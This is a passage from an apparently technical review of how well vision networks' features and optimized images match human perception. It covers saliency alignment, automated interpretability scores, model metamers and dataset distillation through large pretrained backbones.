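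The curve resembles the one Olah proposed, but it describes where networks are sensitive, not how clear their concepts are. Fel and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation for the decline. Some of the latest gains in accuracy may come from learning ImageNet's quirks, including its labeling errors and shortcuts such as telltale backgrounds. If so, the decline might not appear with another measure of capability.

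Finally, the 2023 result concerns minimal perturbations, so it bears more directly on counterfactuals than on feature visualizations. The attack starts from a photograph, stops as soon as the answer is wrong, and does not target a particular class or unit. Its three gradient steps may still miss the smallest change, so Linsley and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 of the networks with a slower and more effective method. The alignment scores from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the short search did not distort them much.

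### Training networks to use the regions people use

If accuracy itself caused the mismatch, it should be hard to improve alignment while keeping accuracy the same. Fel and colleagues tested this with the *neural harmonizer*, a training method that penalizes a network when its gradients differ from the ClickMe maps. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2.$$

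Here $g$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, and $\phi$ is the human map for the same photograph. $P_i$ makes a blurred and shrunken copy, so the comparison covers both fine details and broad regions. $z$ rescales each map to mean zero and standard deviation one. The plus sign then sets negative values to zero, leaving only the regions of above-average importance. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the standard classification error, and the last term discourages large weights $\theta_j$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

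With this loss, the match between a vision transformer's gradients and the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. Linsley and colleagues later trained 14 networks this way. Attacks on these harmonized networks matched the ClickMe maps significantly better than attacks on any other network. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the photograph untouched. The researchers also trained four versions of one small transformer, MaxViT-Tiny, raising the weight on the human maps from 1 to 10. Alignment rose from 45.3% to 59.0%, while accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.1%. At this level of accuracy, alignment therefore depends heavily on the training objective.

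Part of this success comes from the test's design, because the harmonizer trains gradients to match ClickMe maps, the attack follows those gradients, and the score compares the result with ClickMe maps again, though for new photographs. Fel and colleagues also ran a more independent check, in which 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal. As more of the important pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy grew much as people's did, and matched their pattern more closely than the ordinary transformer's did, even though nobody had trained it for this. But the most accurate of the 14 harmonized networks reached only 78.6%, so it's unknown whether the method would work as well for networks about as accurate as EVA-giant (89.57%).

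### A program in place of the participants

In their 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues measured something closer to human understanding by having a program do the forced-choice task. The program uses DreamSim, a model of image similarity whose developers tuned it on human judgments. Let $q^+$ be the test photograph that strongly activates the unit and $q^-$ the one that weakly activates it. $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the corresponding sets of reference images, and $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

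$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability is high when the strong photograph resembles the strong references and the weak photograph doesn't. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged it over 20 trials per unit and called the result the Machine Interpretability Score. The only setting they fitted to human data was $\alpha$, which controls how confident the program is, and they used just 5% of the units with human scores to do it.

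The score agreed closely with the human results from Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 experiment. The correlation was 0.98 for whole-model averages and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human answers limits any method to about 0.82. The 2024 team also used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and gave them to 236 new participants. As predicted, people did better on the easy units than on random ones, and worse on the hard units.

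They then scored more than 70 million units from the 835 models. More accurate ImageNet classifiers had lower average scores, with a correlation of about −0.55. The averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about the same in every model, so most of the difference came from the worst units. In some models, a separate group of units scored near chance. A more accurate classifier can therefore have a lower average score and still contain many units that are easy to understand.

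A single ResNet-50 showed the same pattern during training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the training data, then fell as accuracy continued to improve. Differences in architecture cannot explain this fall, because the parameter count and the set of photographs stayed fixed. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue, which hints at fish, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, the features may have become harder to recognize from overall visual resemblance without becoming meaningless.

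Within networks, wider convolutional and linear layers tended to have higher interpretability scores, perhaps because fewer features have to share a unit. Adding parameters by widening layers might therefore help interpretability, even if more accurate networks tend to score lower. But width also varies with a layer's depth, which may explain part of the association.

Results from other automated measures are more mixed. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) rates how clear a unit's natural exemplars are and checks its ratings against user studies. Transformers usually scored lower, but among convolutional networks, the larger and more accurate ones tended to score higher.

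These results cover only natural exemplars. Zimmermann and colleagues also applied their score to feature visualizations from the small set of models with human data, and it again tracked the human averages well (a correlation of 0.95). They did not produce feature visualizations for the 835 models, so we can't tell from the large-scale decline whether optimized images also become less interpretable.

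### Human-likeness often rises with scale

Other researchers have compared networks with people on natural images, and many of their results suggest the opposite. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that model size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well networks matched human similarity judgments. Training data and objective mattered much more, and models trained on larger, more diverse datasets matched people better than models trained on ImageNet alone.

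Later studies also found an effect of size. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had people learn hidden rules about photographs, such as which of two dinosaurs likes metallic objects, and used representations from 86 networks to predict each choice. Among the vision models, larger size (ρ = 0.48) and more training images (ρ = 0.52) correlated with better predictions, and CLIP models did best. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), larger models also tended to match human similarity ratings of rocks more closely, with notable exceptions. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people across many behavioural experiments, reports a correlation of 0.73 between model size and fit to human behaviour on image tasks, though for relatively few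 models.

The best-controlled evidence comes from Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They trained over 600 networks themselves, varying size and data separately, and compared the networks' classification errors with those of primates. The match kept improving with scale, following the curve

$$S = 1 - 1.4\,\tilde{C}^{-0.06},$$

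where $\tilde{C}$ is the training compute in units of $10^{13}$ operations. The improvement is slow, since halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times more compute ($2^{1/0.06}$). The match with recordings from primate brains levelled off at about 0.48, and extra data helped more than extra parameters.

Size doesn't help with every task or kind of model. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), larger image generators tended to match people's judgments of what looks natural. Image encoders, which turn pictures into representations, are closer to the networks discussed here. Their size correlated modestly with agreement with people on altered faces (0.38) and slightly negatively on lighting (−0.11).

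### Why the trends disagree

The trends can differ because "human-like" covers several nearly unrelated properties. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 69 measures of similarity to human or primate vision across 80 models and found an average correlation of only 0.198 between the measures. In a related comparison of 42 models, agreement between the image regions that matter to a network and those that matter to people did not correlate significantly with any other measure. Demircan and colleagues found a negative correlation (−0.48) between their measure and agreement with ClickMe maps. A network can therefore group objects much as people do and still be sensitive to parts of the image that people ignore.

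Robustness is another separate property. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) scored 118 models on 106 benchmarks and attacked them with AutoAttack, a set of four strong methods. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness (a correlation of about 0.36). Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% against the weakest attack and had no significant link with robustness against the stronger ones. The benchmarks that best predicted robustness all involved texture, including tests of whether a model identifies an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. These robustness scores measure whether an attack succeeds, not whether the resulting change is meaningful to a person.

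Human-likeness matters for explanations when it helps people understand a network's features. Colin and colleagues correlated several kinds of human-likeness with the localizability and semanticity scores of six transformers. Overlap between the image regions important to the model and to people did not predict the scores (correlations of 0.14 to 0.30), which is another reason not to read the ClickMe trend as a trend in legibility. Agreement about fine visual similarity didn't predict them either. Agreement about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, correlated with the scores at about 0.85 on one dataset, but the relationship was weaker and not significant on another. CLIP scored below the supervised ViT-B, even though related models best predicted people's choices in Demircan and colleagues' study.

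## Images and sounds rebuilt from a network's activations

In research on colour vision, a metamer is a light that differs physically from another but looks identical because both produce the same response in the eye. A model metamer is an optimized image or sound that differs from another but produces the same response in a network. People can try to name what a metamer depicts, and researchers can check the answer. This tests optimized images more directly than the large automated comparisons, which measured how networks respond to photographs or to small changes in photographs. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a wide range of vision and hearing models in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

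### How to make a metamer

Feather and colleagues used activation matching, starting from random noise. If $A$ stands for a photograph's activations at a chosen stage and $A'$ for those of the image being adjusted, the search reduces the mismatch

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}.$$

Gradient descent started from noise, to avoid favouring any particular kind of object. It ran for 24,000 steps, and the maximum step size halved every 3,000 steps. The main experiments used no image prior, because a prior could make a metamer recognizable for reasons unrelated to the network.

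The search never reaches a perfect match, so every metamer had to pass two checks. First, its activations had to be far more similar to the photograph's than expected by chance on three measures, with a million random pairs of training images as the baseline. Second, the network had to put the metamer and the photograph in the same category.

Each stage of these networks uses only the output of earlier stages, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage, including the final decision. They don't have to match at earlier stages, and they generally don't.

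Feature visualizations often drive a unit well beyond its usual range and might look strange for that reason. A metamer only has to match a real photograph's activations at one stage of the network, so if it looks like static, an extreme response at that stage can't be the reason.

### What the noise reveals

A linear layer shows where the noise can come from. Suppose the layer multiplies the pixels by a matrix $W$ with far fewer outputs than inputs. Gradient descent can then change the image only by adding combinations of the rows of $W$. If $x_0$ is the photograph, $z$ is the starting noise, and $P$ keeps only the part of an image that the rows of $W$ can express, the search ends at

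$$x^* = P x_0 + (I - P)\,z.$$

The metamer contains the part of the photograph that the layer responds to, plus leftover starting noise in the directions that the layer does not respond to. In the earlier linear example of feature visualization, the noise instead came from faint patterns that the model did respond to.

A late layer discards much of the information in an image. The last pooling layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the layer were linear, a search starting from noise would leave that noise unchanged in at least 98.6% of the dimensions of image space. Whether people can recognize the metamer depends more on which information the layer keeps than on how much, since 2,048 numbers are enough to store a colour thumbnail of 26 by 26 pixels, in which people could still make out many objects. Real networks are also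 nonlinear, so the search may be able to match the activations without recovering any visible part of the photograph.

A network is *invariant* to a change in its input if the change doesn't affect its activations. Recognizing objects requires some invariance, for example to lighting or pose, and people have these invariances too. If a network ignored only differences that people also ignore when naming objects, people should be able to name all its metamers. A metamer that people can't name therefore shows that the network has an invariance people lack.

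Passing this test shows much less than failing it does. A model that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself. The metamers in any experiment are also a small sample of those that exist, and *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* warns that the method of producing them can strongly affect the outcome. One unrecognizable metamer is enough to show that a network doesn't match people, but a ranking of networks by average score could partly reflect which metamers the search tends to find.

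### Ten vision models, including five trained on more data

About 20 people took part in each vision experiment. They saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a bicycle or a knife. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. The images came from 400 photographs, and each participant saw each photograph only once, either unaltered or as a metamer from one stage of one network, so nobody could recognize a metamer from having seen the original.

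Feather and colleagues began with five networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and CORnet-S. People could recognize metamers from the early stages, which still looked much like the original photographs. Recognition declined from stage to stage and was near chance at the last ones, while the networks continued to classify the metamers correctly, as the method requires. Participants' errors on late-stage metamers also had no reliable pattern, such as consistently mistaking cats for dogs. Three of these networks ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain responses.

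The second experiment covered five models trained on much larger datasets. Two were CLIP models. Two others, a ResNet-50 and a larger ResNeXt-101, were trained first on 940 million public images with hashtags and then on ImageNet. The fifth, a large vision transformer called ViT-L/16, was first trained on about 14 million images in about 21,000 categories. Human recognition again fell to near chance at the late stages of all five models.

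The hashtag-trained ResNet-50 offers the cleanest comparison because it has the same architecture as the ordinary ResNet-50 and also finished its training on ImageNet, but had previously been trained on over 700 times as many images. Its late-stage metamers were still unrecognizable. Extra data may have brought a modest improvement at intermediate stages, but different people judged the two groups of five models, and Feather and colleagues report no direct statistical comparison between the groups.

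However, these results don't show that metamers become less recognizable as models grow more capable. People's recognition of metamers from the last stage of AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the ten models, was near chance, so the newer models' metamers could hardly be less recognizable. HMAX, a much shallower model designed largely by hand to imitate the visual system, had comparably unrecognizable metamers at its last stage, and a classifier built on that stage had low accuracy on ImageNet. A network therefore doesn't have to be large, accurate or broadly trained to produce metamers that are meaningless to people.

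Another analysis supports the same conclusion. Networks trained on much larger datasets tend to handle unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs, better. Across 26 models, including those trained on larger datasets, performance on two benchmarks of this ability did not correlate significantly with how well people recognized final-stage metamers (−0.16 and −0.17).

### Networks without labels, and networks that listen

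Labels might be the cause, because a network that only has to output "dog" can discard everything else about the picture. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar activations to different versions of the same photograph, such as two crops. Some had more recognizable metamers than their supervised counterparts at intermediate stages, but recognition also approached chance at the final stages. Two networks trained on repainted photographs, which make a network rely less on texture and more on shape, had metamers that were no more recognizable than those of the standard versions.

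The same problem appears in two speech-recognition networks that learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording. Both start with a fixed simulation of how the inner ear separates sound into frequencies. Participants listened to metamers and typed which of 793 words they heard. Recognition dropped sharply for late-stage metamers, which sounded like noise.

The noise doesn't seem to come mainly from a poor search. The activations generally matched well, and the remaining differences in match quality explained little or none of the variation in how well people recognized the metamers. In a laboratory experiment with ten people, a different optimization algorithm made ResNet-50's metamers look different without making them easier to recognize.

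### What made metamers easier to recognize

Adversarial training helped the most consistently. Feather and colleagues tested three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and two of AlexNet, and people recognized the metamers of all five significantly better than those of the standard networks. To test whether any perturbation would help, they also trained networks with random perturbations as large as the adversarial ones, but this did not bring the same benefit. The late-stage metamers of the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognize than photographs. Even these scores somewhat overstate how recognizable the metamers were, because people chose from 16 icons, and a badly distorted image can be enough to rule out most of them.

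For the speech networks, people recognized the metamers better in four of five cases when the perturbations changed the sound wave itself. The improvement was larger, and appeared in every network tested, when the perturbations changed the output of the simulated ear instead.

The metamers of adversarially trained networks look smoother, so a smoothness penalty might make metamers easier to recognize without retraining the network. Feather and colleagues tested this on AlexNet by adding the penalty from Mahendran and Vedaldi's work on inverting representations to the search for metamers, and tuned it to give it a good chance of working. Recognition improved, but less than with adversarial training. The penalty also tended to worsen the match between the activations, so some of the gain may have come from relaxing the requirement that they match. The experiment tested only one simple prior,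 and a stronger one, such as building the image at several resolutions, might help more.

Across 26 vision models, robustness to adversarial attacks correlated with human recognition of final-stage metamers (ρ = 0.73), but mostly because the adversarially trained models scored higher on both. Feather and colleagues then examined 25 adversarially trained models that varied considerably in robustness and found a correlation of only 0.31, which was not significant (p = 0.099). A moderate relationship is still possible, because with 25 models a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant.

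Two modified versions of AlexNet provide a sharper test. LowpassAlexNet blurs its activation maps before shrinking them, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training. The two were equally robust to standard adversarial attacks, and VOneAlexNet was more robust to two other kinds. But people recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers much better, especially those from intermediate stages. Higher accuracy can't explain this, because the researchers stopped LowpassAlexNet's training early to keep it from being more accurate than VOneAlexNet.

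This result fits with Olah and colleagues' 2017 finding that part of the noise in feature visualizations comes from the layers that shrink the image. A small change to the architecture can apparently remove some of the noise without making the network more capable, though the change made little difference to metamers from the final stages.

A network can be robust without having recognizable metamers, because the two properties concern opposite errors. Robustness means that images which look the same to people get the same answer from the network, while recognizable metamers require that images which are the same to the network also look alike to people. A network that answered "dog" to every image would be perfectly robust, since no perturbation could change its answer, but its final output would be the same for images that look nothing alike.

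### Quirks of a single network

Other networks usually couldn't recognize the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50 either. Feather and colleagues tested each model's metamers on all the other models for the same sense, vision or hearing, and the models' average accuracy on each set closely tracked human accuracy. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for both people and other networks to recognize. Much of the noise therefore seems to come from *idiosyncratic invariances*, differences that one network doesn't respond to but people and other networks do.

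Feather and colleagues suggest that training leaves much of a network's behaviour undetermined. Many different functions fit the training data equally well, so networks can agree on natural images and still respond differently to images unlike anything in the data. This explanation differs from the idea that accurate networks share useful features that people lack. If networks shared such features, they should recognize one another's strange metamers.

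An unrecognizable metamer may therefore be a poor guide to what the network does with ordinary photographs. It shows that the layer can't distinguish a certain patch of static from a dog, but this matters only if someone shows the network that static. Feather and colleagues point out that similar models often agree closely with people in experiments on natural images and sounds.

### Metamers for several networks at once

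If the noise comes from the quirks of one network, an image optimized for several networks should contain less of it, much as Wang and colleagues' distilled data became clearer when they had to work across many starting weights. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by generating images that match a photograph's activations in three or four networks at once. Their algorithm takes ten steps to reduce the mismatch in one network before moving to the next, cycling through the set for a total of 40,000 steps with four networks. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

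Metamers made from a single network again quickly became unrecognizable in deeper layers. Those made from a set of four ordinary convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B) were still recognizable at 80% depth, as were those from a set of three adversarially trained convolutional networks. Metamers from a set of four ordinary transformers looked unnatural and were unrecognizable. Those from the adversarially trained versions looked natural, but other networks often misclassified them.

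Lukas and colleagues did not test these images on human participants. They judged the images' appearance by eye and with automated measures of image quality, and used about 25 other networks to measure recognizability. They report an average accuracy of 42% for late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20% in most of their earlier experiments. Other networks are a reasonable substitute for people when the metamers come from a single network, since Feather and colleagues found that network and human recognition agree closely in that case. The substitution is riskier for metamers optimized against several networks, because attackers use the same strategy to make adversarial examples that fool networks they had no access to, and those examples don't have to mean anything to people. Human and network judgements can also disagree on metamers from adversarially trained transformers, which looked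 clear to the researchers although other networks recognized them poorly.

A metamer for four networks reflects what all four preserve, and the optimization suppresses what is peculiar to each. The metamer is therefore better evidence about what networks of this kind have in common, but the method removes peculiarities that someone auditing one particular model may need.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, provide some evidence of how widely networks share their invariances. They used the features of 80 image classifiers to predict activity in two visual areas of the human brain, then optimized metamers that preserved these predictions for all the classifiers in one architectural family, such as VGG or ViT. An error of 0 means that a metamer and its original lead to identical predictions,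 and 1 means that the predictions differ as much as those for two unrelated photographs do on average. The error was 0.09 for models in the family that produced the metamer and 0.41 for models in other families. The 0.09 is low partly because the search minimized the mismatch for those models. The 0.41 suggests that invariances carry over to other architectures only in part, at least for these predicted brain responses.

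### Newer models

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can recognize metamers from a vision or speech model released since 2024. Recent work has applied the method to other kinds of models. For example, *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that process graphs.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) searched for human metamers, which are images altered in ways that change a network's activations but that people don't notice. Kamao and colleagues started from a photograph, changed it step by step along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and used participants' answers to find the point at which the change became noticeable. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones, which Kamao and colleagues interpret as a poorer match between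 people and the network in early processing. Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch in late stages, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because Feather and colleagues looked for the reverse, changes that people notice but that barely affect the network's activations.

The evidence on scale therefore still comes mainly from the five larger-data models from 2023. Repeating the test on newer models would be fairly easy, since each of the original vision experiments needed only about 20 participants. If final-stage scores stayed near chance, they would probably be the least informative result, so comparing how deep into each network people can still recognize the metamers would be more useful.

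## Training images distilled through large vision models

The metamer experiments covered only a few foundation models, but researchers have since used several of them to optimize distilled images, which form miniature training sets. The first such sets, from 2018, often looked like noise because they encoded the quirks of one set of starting weights. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a linear model with $D$ input variables, no set of fewer than $D$ examples can take every starting point to the best solution in one step. A few images therefore have to exploit something that the expected starting points have in common. In *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022), Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues recorded how networks' weights changed as they learned from real data, then adjusted the synthetic images until training on them led to similar weights. This method produced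 more accurate networks and allowed higher resolutions.

Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, changed the task by keeping a large pretrained network, called the backbone, fixed and training only a linear classifier on its features. Because the backbone no longer starts from random weights, those weights can't be the cause of any remaining noise.

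### Linear Gradient Matching

Their method, *Linear Gradient Matching*, starts each step by drawing a random linear classifier $W$. It passes a batch of real photographs and the synthetic images through the backbone and this classifier, and calculates the classification error for each group. It then works out how each group would change $W$ if someone trained on it. These two changes are the gradients of the errors $\ell_{\text{real}}$ and $\ell_{\text{syn}}$, and the loss measures how much their directions differ:

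$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{real}}}{\partial W},\; \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{syn}}}{\partial W}\right).$$

The loss is 0 when both groups would update the classifier in the same direction. The method backpropagates this loss through the backbone to the synthetic images, adjusts them slightly, and draws a new $W$. It repeats this 5,000 times.

Three additions keep the images from fitting one backbone too closely. The method builds each image as a sum of layers from 1 by 1 to 256 by 256 pixels, an idea from Fort and Whitaker's work with CLIP. It adjusts the image in a colour space that removes the usual correlations between red, green and blue. It also makes several randomly flipped, cropped and noisy copies of each image at every step, so the image has to work in every version.

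Xia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*, worked out what this loss rewards. A classifier with small random weights gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of about $1/C$. The gradient for class $c$ then simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_c} \approx \frac{C-1}{C^2}\left(\bar{\phi}_{\text{other}} - \bar{\phi}_c\right),$$

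where $\bar{\phi}_c$ is the average of the backbone's features over the images in the class and $\bar{\phi}_{\text{other}}$ is the average over all the other images. The random classifier has almost disappeared from the formula. When Xia and colleagues used one fixed classifier or this formula instead of drawing a new classifier each time, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

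The synthetic goose therefore has to differ from the other synthetic images in the same direction as the average goose photograph differs from other photographs. This is close to activation matching, with a class average as the target instead of a single photograph. But the cosine doesn't depend on the overall size of the differences, so the search can exaggerate them. This fits what Cazenavette and colleagues found when they distilled ten classes of fruit: the distilled images' features usually lay at the edge of their class's cluster of photographs or outside it. A distilled image is probably more like a caricature than a typical example. That may help in training a classifier, but it makes the image a less reliable guide to ordinary photographs.

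Cazenavette and colleagues used four backbones: CLIP, DINOv2, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3. MoCo-v3 learned without labels by comparing different views of photographs, and EVA-02's training combined several methods. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on ImageNet.

| Training images | CLIP | DINOv2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random photograph per class | 31.7% | 50.3% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
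| One photograph per class, closest to the class average | 53.9% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 57.4% |
| One distilled image per class | 63.0% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 63.2% |
| All 1.3 million photographs | 78.7% | 83.0% | 81.7% | 76.5% |

The distilled images are not copies of useful photographs. When Cazenavette and colleagues replaced each one with the photograph whose features were most similar, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 67.7% for DINOv2 and from 63.0% to 38.8% for CLIP.

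They describe the images as remarkably realistic, with a different style for each backbone. This is their own judgement, since they did not ask other people to identify the images. Still, the pictures in the paper show that optimizing an input through a broadly trained model does not always produce visual noise.

### The noise helps one backbone

Cazenavette and colleagues removed the additions one at a time to find out what each contributed. They used ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, and tested each set of images on the backbone that produced it and on the other three.

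| Version of the method | Accuracy on the same backbone | Accuracy on other backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.2% | 77.8% |
| Without the colour step | 86.5% | 76.4% |
| Single pixels instead of layers | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| Without the altered copies | 68.6% | 33.3% |

The third row, where the search adjusted pixels directly, is the most informative. High-frequency patterns filled these images and made them much less coherent. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on the backbone that produced the images, but by 10.7 points on the others. The contrast was sharpest for CLIP's images, where accuracy fell by 1.4 points on CLIP itself and 18.1 points on other backbones. If the high-frequency patterns had contained generally useful information about pineapples or geese, they should have helped the other backbones too. The illegible part of these images therefore seems largely specific to one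 model, as it was for metamers.

It's less clear what the patterns do on the backbone used to make the images. They could be details that this backbone responds to and other networks don't, or harmless leftovers from the search that happen to disturb other networks. Training again on blurred copies of the images would help separate these explanations, because blurring would lower accuracy on the original backbone only if the patterns were useful there.

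The noisy images also contained much that the backbones have in common. They gave an average accuracy of 67.1% on backbones that weren't used to make them, slightly more than the 64.3% from one random photograph per class. The images made without altered copies transferred much worse and looked less like static. Cazenavette and colleagues describe them as blobs of colour with a hint of geometry.

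Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models*, provide an even stronger contrast. They avoided gradient matching by using a kind of linear classifier that has an exact solution. If $X$ contains the features of the synthetic images and $Y$ their labels, the best classifier is

$$W^* = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} Y,$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly large weights count against a solution and $I$ is the identity matrix. Their method calculates $W^*$, checks how well it classifies real photographs, and adjusts the pixels of the synthetic images to improve it. The resulting images are highly textured and, as Peng and colleagues write, "do not resemble natural images". With DINOv2, they nevertheless brought a new classifier to 75.6% on the full ImageNet, practically the same as the 75.0% from Linear Gradient Matching.

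A classifier on top of DINOv2 can therefore learn equally well from realistic pictures and from strange textures, so DINOv2 alone doesn't determine how a distilled image looks. However, the two methods' images differ greatly in how well they transfer to other models. On ImageNet-100, Peng and colleagues' DINOv2 images gave 89.2% accuracy on DINOv2 but an average of only 50.9% on the other three backbones, where one random photograph per class would have given about 61%.

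Another of their experiments suggests that poor transfer is not a reliable measure of noise. They replaced the score for classifying photographs with a simpler squared error while still optimizing pixels directly. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points on DINOv2 and by 13.4 points on the other backbones. The choice of score can therefore damage transfer almost as selectively as the choice between pixels and layers.

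Good transfer doesn't show that an image is legible either, because networks can share features that mean nothing to people. Transfer is a useful test of whether a pattern is peculiar to one network, but legibility has to be tested with people. Cazenavette and colleagues found that transfer between two backbones depended on how similarly they organize images, measured by how many of each image's nearest neighbours were the same in both. CLIP and MoCo-v3 had the fewest neighbours in common, and images distilled through one transferred worst to the other.

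### Does the most accurate backbone give the best images?

DINOv2 was the most accurate of the four backbones when using all the training data, and its distilled images transferred best to other models. Cazenavette and colleagues took this as a sign that a model's quality affects how well its images work on other models. If so, models with higher benchmark accuracy might produce optimized inputs with fewer quirks specific to one model, rather than inputs that look more like noise.

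Two later methods, Peng and colleagues' exact solution and Xia and colleagues' Statistical Flow Matching, let us check whether this advantage comes from DINOv2 or from how the images are optimized. Xia and colleagues developed Statistical Flow Matching from their analysis of the gradient. It keeps the layered images of Linear Gradient Matching but calculates the class averages once from the whole dataset, instead of estimating them from a new batch at every step. The last three columns show the average accuracy on ImageNet-100 for the three backbones that did not produce the images.

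| Backbone that produced the images | Its accuracy with all the data | Linear Gradient Matching | Statistical Flow Matching | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 95.2% | 80.9% | 82.8% | 50.9% |
| EVA-02 | 94.1% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 52.2% |
| CLIP | 92.5% | 75.4% | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| MoCo-v3 | 89.4% | 78.2% | 82.0% | 52.3% |

DINOv2's lead shrinks to 0.8 points with Statistical Flow Matching and disappears with the exact solution. MoCo-v3, the least accurate backbone, comes second even with Linear Gradient Matching.

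These averages put DINOv2 at a slight disadvantage, because each row leaves out a different backbone and DINOv2's row leaves out the one on which classifiers do best. When the images are compared on one backbone at a time, DINOv2's were the best imported images for all three other backbones with Linear Gradient Matching, but only for MoCo-v3 with either of the later methods. The original result therefore seems to depend heavily on the optimizer. Four backbones with different training data and objectives also could not isolate an effect of accuracy.

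Xia and colleagues also judged their images clearer than those from Linear Gradient Matching, with fewer artifacts, though again nobody tested this with human viewers. They attribute the artifacts to class averages that shift from batch to batch. Both methods used one altered copy per step in their comparison. The averages are part of the score, so improving the score can apparently clean up a picture even when the backbone and the image prior stay the same.

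Their experiments also give a reason not to use training value as a substitute for such a test, because making an image more useful for training can make it clearer or less clear. Xia and colleagues compared their full method with a variant that matched only the class's own average and ignored its contrast with other classes. On ImageNet-100, the full method trained better classifiers (81.5% against 79.4% for images from CLIP), although they describe its images as having a "misty quality". On the ten fruit classes, the full method produced fragmented images and the variant did slightly better.

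A recognizable distilled image does not mean that the backbone's individual features are easy to understand. When Colin and colleagues asked people to locate the features of six models in photographs, DINOv2 came last. A distilled image only has to combine many features into something typical of a class, which it can do even if each feature is hard to interpret.

### Larger backbones

All the distilled images in these three studies come from backbones of one size, ViT-B, so the comparisons can't show an effect of parameter count. Xia and colleagues distilled images using the ViT-B version of DINOv2, then also tested them on a smaller and a larger version. Accuracy was 84.9% on the smaller model, 90.6% on the original and 90.4% on the larger one. The images remained useful for the larger model, but we can't infer from this what images distilled from that model would look like.

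Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Dataset Distillation*, did vary the size of the network that produced the images, using a different method. It starts from noise and adjusts a batch of images until the pretrained network assigns them to the right classes, while also matching the mean and variance of the network's activations to values stored during training. They then trained new networks from scratch on the images and measured those networks' accuracy on ImageNet.

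Larger models produced less useful images if they had learned from labels, but more useful images if they had learned without them. A new network trained on 50 images per class reached 43.2% with images from a self-supervised ResNet-18, 46.6% with images from a self-supervised ResNet-50, and 47.7% with images from a self-supervised ResNet-101. Making a self-supervised ResNet-50 wider brought small gains that soon levelled off.

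Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the stored means and variances. These values varied less across channels in larger supervised networks, which left the search with less guidance, and varied more in self-supervised networks. The paper also presents a theorem that self-supervised statistics are more informative, but the proof assumes that their variance is larger, so the evidence for this claim comes from the measurements.

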